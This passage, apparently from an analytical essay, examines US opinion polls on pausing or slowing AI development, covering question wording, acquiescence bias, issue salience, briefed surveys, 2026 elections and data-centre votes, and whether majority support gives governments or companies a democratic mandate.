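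Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, probably explains much of the remaining gap. The 71% had agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". But 37% of those with an opinion also agreed with the opposite statement, which began "I oppose". The two figures add up to 108%, so at least about 8% must have agreed with both. If we instead count those who rejected the "oppose" statement as supporters, support is 63%, close to the 60% who thought AI was moving too fast.

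The average answers show the same pattern. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, report an average of 4.90 for the "support" statement and 3.40 for the "oppose" statement, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). If people had answered consistently, the averages would have added up to 8, but they add up to 8.30. Reversing the "oppose" score gives 8 − 3.40 = 4.60, and averaging that with 4.90 gives 4.75. This is still above the scale's midpoint of 4, so acquiescence explains only part of the measured support for slowing AI.

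Bullock and colleagues also found that people who saw more risk in AI were much more likely to support slowing it, after controlling for trust and demographics. This suggests that the answers reflect more than a habit of agreeing, but the survey also measured perceived risk by asking people to agree with statements, so that habit may have strengthened the link.

The question format matters even more when polls ask about a ban. In the AIMS survey, 63% of those with an opinion agreed with banning AI smarter than humans. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, which also offered the option of waiting for proof of safety, only 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

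Headlines can distort poll results further. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* cites a Fox News poll of December 2025 under the heading "80% of Voters Say Go Slow on AI Development", but describes eight in ten voters as favouring a "careful approach" to managing AI's risks. A company could follow that approach by testing more, without slowing down much. When Fox asked 1,005 registered voters about speed in January 2026, 59% said that the use of AI was moving too quickly and 33% that the pace was about right. That question was still about the use of AI, so someone who dislikes chatbots in schools could answer "too quickly" without wanting laboratories to slow their research.

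Public Citizen also cites an Ipsos poll of March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it, so at least 42% agreed with both. The statements are compatible, but advocates of a slowdown could quote the first and opponents the second.

### Objections to the questionnaires, and replies

One commenter in an online discussion of AIPI's 2023 survey broadly accepted its results but objected that several long questions, some running to many paragraphs, favoured caution. AI Impacts calls AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and warns that Public First, Rethink Priorities and the progressive group Data for Progress may also have agendas.

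PauseAI does not appear to have published a reply to this criticism. The same commenter replied that AIPI also asked many short questions that don't have this problem, and doubted that anyone could reword them to get the opposite result. Elsey and Moss likewise say that support for a pause holds up across different framings.

No reasonable wording seems likely to produce a majority for speeding up AI. The share who want faster development is 12% or less in the polls by AIPI, Public First, Quinnipiac and CBS. The closest to an exception is a Data for Progress poll in which 56% agreed with a message for slowing AI and 35% agreed with a message against slowing it.

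But many people prefer the current pace, so showing that few want AI to go faster does not show that most want it to go slower. Advocates need the polls with a middle option to show that, and most of those from 2026 do support their claim.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, published a harsher attack, *Polling as Propaganda*, in 2026. It accuses Blue Rose Research of writing its March survey to help Democrats find campaign messages. One question asked people to choose between helping workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and giving companies incentives, even if they eliminated jobs. ITIF called this a false choice, because new technology can also raise living standards. It also objected that Blue Rose tested an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within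 five years, a figure with no credible basis.

These are good reasons to distrust the survey's results on jobs and inequality, but weaker reasons to distrust its result on pace. Blue Rose asked about pace in neutral terms, with a middle option, and the 57% who said "too fast" was a smaller share than Pew, AP-NORC or Fox found in 2026. ITIF itself accepts that public anxiety about AI is real.

Researchers can also avoid a single forced choice by running a conjoint experiment, in which people compare policy packages whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries and found that respondents on average preferred safety to innovation. The experiment was about regulation, so it does not show how many people would accept a pause.

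Another objection is that respondents picture different things when a pollster says "AI". In October 2025 Second Raven, which uses AI interviewers to follow up on survey answers, asked 500 adults whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, and then what they had been picturing. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. Most respondents had pictured tools such as ChatGPT, and others virtual assistants, fitness trackers or something futuristic.

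Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports an even bigger divide between people who judged AI only by its effects on individuals and those who also considered society. In the first group, 62% saw more benefits and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered society, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed. People who already distrust AI may be more likely to mention jobs or privacy, so this does not prove that thinking about society makes people more sceptical.

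The way a question describes AI may also affect the answers. Elsey and Moss found that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, but only 9% had said so in a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines. The surveys also used different answer options and samples, so the description may explain only part of the gap.

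Advocates can reply that confusion about the word "AI" does not obviously favour their side. If Second Raven is right, many people judge AI by the tools they use and like, which should make them less willing to slow it down. The objection is more serious for the argument that polls support a pause on the most advanced systems. Someone who supports pausing "some kinds of AI development" may be thinking of deepfakes or automated hiring, and a halt to training frontier models might not stop either.

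## Whether majority support amounts to a democratic mandate

A poll majority amounts to a mandate only if it is strong and specific enough to justify a government adopting the policy. The majorities for slowing AI may not meet this standard. People who want AI to slow down may not care much about the issue, may not have considered the downsides, or may vote based on other issues. Many also know little about the technology.

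### How much the issue matters to voters

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. Gallup regularly asks Americans to say in their own words what they think is "the most important problem facing this country today" (Gallup 2026, July toplines). In 2023, fewer than 1% named AI, according to AI Impacts. The closest category in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, "advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1% between April and September 2026.

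Gallup's question sets a high bar, because respondents have to think of AI without prompting and put it ahead of everything else. It can also miss people who worry about AI's effects. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If Gallup had called him, he might have answered "jobs", and Gallup would have counted that as an economic problem.

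But AI also ranks low when pollsters include it in a list of issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues they cared about, although half of them said it was moving too fast. The poll was for Who Decides, a new nonprofit founded by Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember who had run for Congress on regulating AI. The group presumably wanted AI to rank higher, which makes the result more credible.

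Other surveys before the November midterm elections had similar results. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. In April, 93% of the senior congressional staffers surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected inflation and the cost of living to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters, while 6% expected AI or data centers to be.

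A member of Congress who ignores the majority on AI therefore has little to fear from voters. This helps explain why Congress hasn't slowed AI, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would lack public authority. Few people would call aircraft safety the country's most important problem, yet regulators can ground an unsafe plane. Low salience matters more for a pause because regulators already have legal powers over aircraft, while a pause would probably need a new law with large economic effects. Legislators might reasonably want to know that people care about the issue before passing such a law.

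Advocates can also reply that laws are often weak even where large majorities have long wanted stronger ones. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) compares AI regulation with gun control. Between 56% and 58% of Americans want stricter gun laws and close to 90% support background checks, but Congress rarely acts. People usually blame lobbyists, who are better funded and better organized than the scattered majority.

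Voters have also had trouble telling the parties apart on AI. In AP-NORC's September survey, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% trusted neither, Labow reports. In July, Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. An issue is unlikely to decide many votes if most voters don't think either party represents them on it, so AI's low salience may partly reflect what politicians have offered.

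Bores told Fortune that most voters already have answers in mind on subjects like Medicare, but that with AI "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs". If he is right, the majorities for slowing AI could still change a lot once the parties take clear sides.

### When slowing down has a price

A slowdown might mean falling behind China or waiting longer for new medicines. The polls give some evidence of how people weigh these drawbacks, but few questions make respondents choose between slowing AI and avoiding them.

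AP-NORC asked adults how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to competing with China and to economic growth.

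These ratings suggest that fear of China does not dominate public opinion. But respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them important. If 80% gave high priority to human control and 45% to competing with China, at least 25% must have given high priority to both. The survey doesn't show what those people would give up if the two goals conflicted.

When surveys force a choice, respondents usually favour caution. Ipsos found in September that 73% prioritised safe development over staying ahead of other countries. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a report on a July 2026 survey, found that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Concerns about jobs mostly favour caution too, since people who want the government to protect workers may see slowing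 AI as a way to do it.

None of these questions is about whether the United States should pause if China did not. PauseAI could fairly say that it isn't proposing this, because it wants a halt everywhere. But an American government would still have to decide what to do before other countries agreed, and general support for caution does not show whether the public would accept pausing alone.

### What people think after a briefing

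Pollsters can address the complaint that respondents haven't thought about AI by giving them information to consider first. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation does this with what it calls a policymaking simulation. For its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 1,202 adults from opt-in panels spent about 20 minutes on a questionnaire in the summer of 2025. They read background on AI's benefits and dangers, then a description of each proposal. For most proposals they also read arguments for and against, and rated how convincing each one was. They then rated the proposal's acceptability from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and said whether they favoured or opposed it.

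| Proposal | Favour (%) | Rated above 5 for acceptability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release for AI that makes high-stakes decisions | 79 | 70 |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 78 | 70 |
| Disclosure to the government of how companies trained their AI | 74 | 65 |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) | 80 | 74 |
| A ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80 | 74 |
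| A treaty prohibiting weapons that choose to fire without a human | 74 | 66 |

The opposing arguments were more than token. The program drew some of them from the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, the think tank that criticised Blue Rose's polling. In the section on testing before release, 60% found it convincing that so much caution would hurt innovation and deprive people of some of AI's benefits. But 84% found it convincing that caution was better "even if it means slowing down some innovation", so at least 44% found both arguments convincing. Some of them may have agreed with whatever they read, but many probably thought each side had a point and still favoured testing.

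The treaty on autonomous weapons is the closest of these proposals to an international pause, because it would ban a class of systems and let a United Nations agency inspect for compliance. Respondents read the argument that countries and terrorist groups that refused to sign, or cheated, would gain an advantage. Although 60% found this argument convincing, 74% favoured the treaty. People can therefore support a restriction despite concerns about rivals, at least when the restriction is a treaty and the technology is a weapon.

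The study is weaker evidence for a pause. It included no question about one, and a company could satisfy every requirement for civilian AI in the table while continuing to train more powerful systems. Participants also gave their verdict only after the briefing, so the results do not show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. A deliberative poll would be a better test. In that method, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample answers a questionnaire, discusses the issue in small groups with balanced materials and access to experts, and then answers the questionnaire again.

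Without a briefing, many people know little about AI. Rutgers researchers asked 5,154 adults whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, and the average score was 48%, about what guessing would be expected to produce. Yet 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they did, but they scored only 49%.

The same survey project found a partisan shift that also raises doubts about how settled opinions are. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, while confidence among the whole population had barely changed. Many people probably took their view of AI from their party as the parties' positions changed. Opinion on regulation was less partisan, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting it to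 be strict.

When critics object that the public knows little about AI, advocates of a pause can fairly reply that democracies do not require voters to pass a test, and that few voters could explain how regulators assess a new drug. If the moral premise about consent is right, public ignorance also counts against the companies, because people who don't understand a risk can't have given informed consent to it. This supports the claim that companies lack a mandate, but it gives much less support to the claim that governments should impose a pause, since a poorly informed majority may also struggle to judge whether a pause would work.

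### What elections have tested

Votes carry more weight than survey answers because they have consequences. Both advocates and opponents of a pause could cite either of two sets of votes from 2026.

Bores, a former Palantir engineer, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI, and then ran in the Democratic primary for an open seat in Congress. Before the vote, he presented his race as a signal to every other politician (The Nation, *Alex Bores*, 2026). Leading the Future, a political fund backed partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $7.6 million against him, according to Gioino. Public First Action, which had $20 million from Anthropic, spent money supporting him. Bores lost the race, in which outside spending passed $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

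Bores's defeat is weak evidence of how voters view a pause. He ran on regulation, and the voters were Democrats in one New York district who had many other reasons to choose between the candidates. Both sides also spent so much that it is hard to separate the voters' views on AI from the effect of the advertising. A victory would have been equally weak evidence that the district wanted AI development to stop.

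Opponents of data centers did much better. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in 10 states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Earlier national polls had also found opposition. Seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48% of Americans were strongly opposed, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026).

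Advocates can point out that these voters had a binding choice about expanding AI and chose to restrict it, even though a data center can bring a town tax revenue and construction work. But opponents campaigned on electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). A resident could vote against a data center for those reasons and be happy for a company to build it in another county. Enough local refusals might slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but voters were not asked whether they wanted that.

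### The comparison with factory farming

Polls can also find high support for a policy that few people would accept in practice. In some surveys, almost half of American adults back a ban on factory farming, which produces most of the country's meat, yet most of these supporters still eat its products. Sceptics argue that support for a pause on AI may be just as shallow, since agreeing with a vague proposal in a survey requires no sacrifice.

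One reply is that a ban on factory farming would raise the price of food that people buy every week, while a pause on training new models would leave existing chatbots available, so most people would not expect to lose anything they already have. Respondents may also feel pressure to condemn factory farming because they think others disapprove of it. Researchers who looked briefly for similar pressure in answers about AI found no evidence of it in either direction.

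Support for a pause on AI has held up much better across polls than support in the farming case, which fell to close to 15% when researchers tried to reproduce the result. In every 2023 poll on a pause that AI Impacts lists, about half or more of respondents supported one and no more than a quarter opposed it. The AI majorities are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one badly written question.

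The reply is weaker on drawbacks that respondents can't see. A long pause could delay medical treatments or reduce the value of retirement savings invested in technology companies, and survey questions seldom mention either effect. The drawbacks may become more obvious as people rely more on AI. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and 27% used AI every day.

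Support also depends on whether respondents can choose something milder. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI and ban superintelligence. Support for a specific bill is closer to a mandate than support for caution in general. But when two polls later that month offered slowing AI development as well as stopping it, only 12% and 30% of adults chose to stop. The bill also combines two policies, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted each.

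### Delegates, trustees and unelected companies

The opinion of even an informed majority that cared a great deal about AI would not settle what a government must do. That depends on what elected representatives owe their voters.

Elected representatives can be seen as delegates, who should carry out their constituents' wishes, or as trustees, who should use their own judgment in their constituents' interest. Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of the trustee view in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774, after they elected him to Parliament. "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment," he told them, adding that a representative who sacrificed that judgment to their opinion would betray them.

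President Trump's rejection of a slowdown is easiest to defend on the trustee view. He told reporters in September that "we're leading China in AI" and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix records. He also said that guardrails were possible. A trustee may know things about foreign rivals that survey respondents do not, and may reasonably give competition with China more weight than they do. In AP-NORC's survey, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but some may have disapproved because they dislike him in general, so the result does not show how many people support a slowdown.

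Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), a standard work on the subject, takes a position between the two views. Pitkin argued that representatives must act in their constituents' interest and should not normally go against their wishes. When representatives do, they owe their constituents a good explanation of how the decision serves their interests. By this standard, Trump could reject a pause despite the polls, but he would owe the public such an explanation. Competition with China is the right kind of explanation, but whether it is good enough depends on how much of a lead the United States would lose and whether China would agree to stop too.

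The trustee view gives AI companies much less support than it gives governments. Burke's argument applies to people whom voters chose and can remove, and nobody elected the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic. Advocates of a pause can therefore accept that governments may overrule public opinion and still deny that a company may do so by default.

Defenders of the companies could answer that the voters' representatives have authorized the companies to continue, because they operate legally under an elected government that has considered a slowdown and rejected it. This gives the companies real legal authority, but it isn't evidence that the public consents. If Bores's race could not show what his district thought about AI, a presidential election fought on many issues can hardly show that the country approved of building AI as fast as possible. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Myth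 of the Presidential Mandate* (1990) that winning an election does not show that voters endorsed the winner's policies.

The claim that a pause would be legitimate is the strongest of the argument's three conclusions, provided that Congress enacts the pause and it has a clear condition for ending. The low priority that voters give to AI does little to weaken this claim, because a government does not override its citizens by adopting a policy that most of them mildly favour. The claim is weaker for an open-ended halt, which few people choose when offered a slowdown instead.

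It does not follow from the polls that governments should impose a pause. A representative acting as a trustee, who relies on their own judgment, could reject one. Even a delegate, who follows constituents' wishes, would need clearer instructions, because many of the people who supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey also supported continued development under heavy regulation.

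The claim that companies lack a mandate is the least weakened by the evidence on how much people know about AI and how important they consider it, but it still depends on the moral premise that companies needed a mandate.
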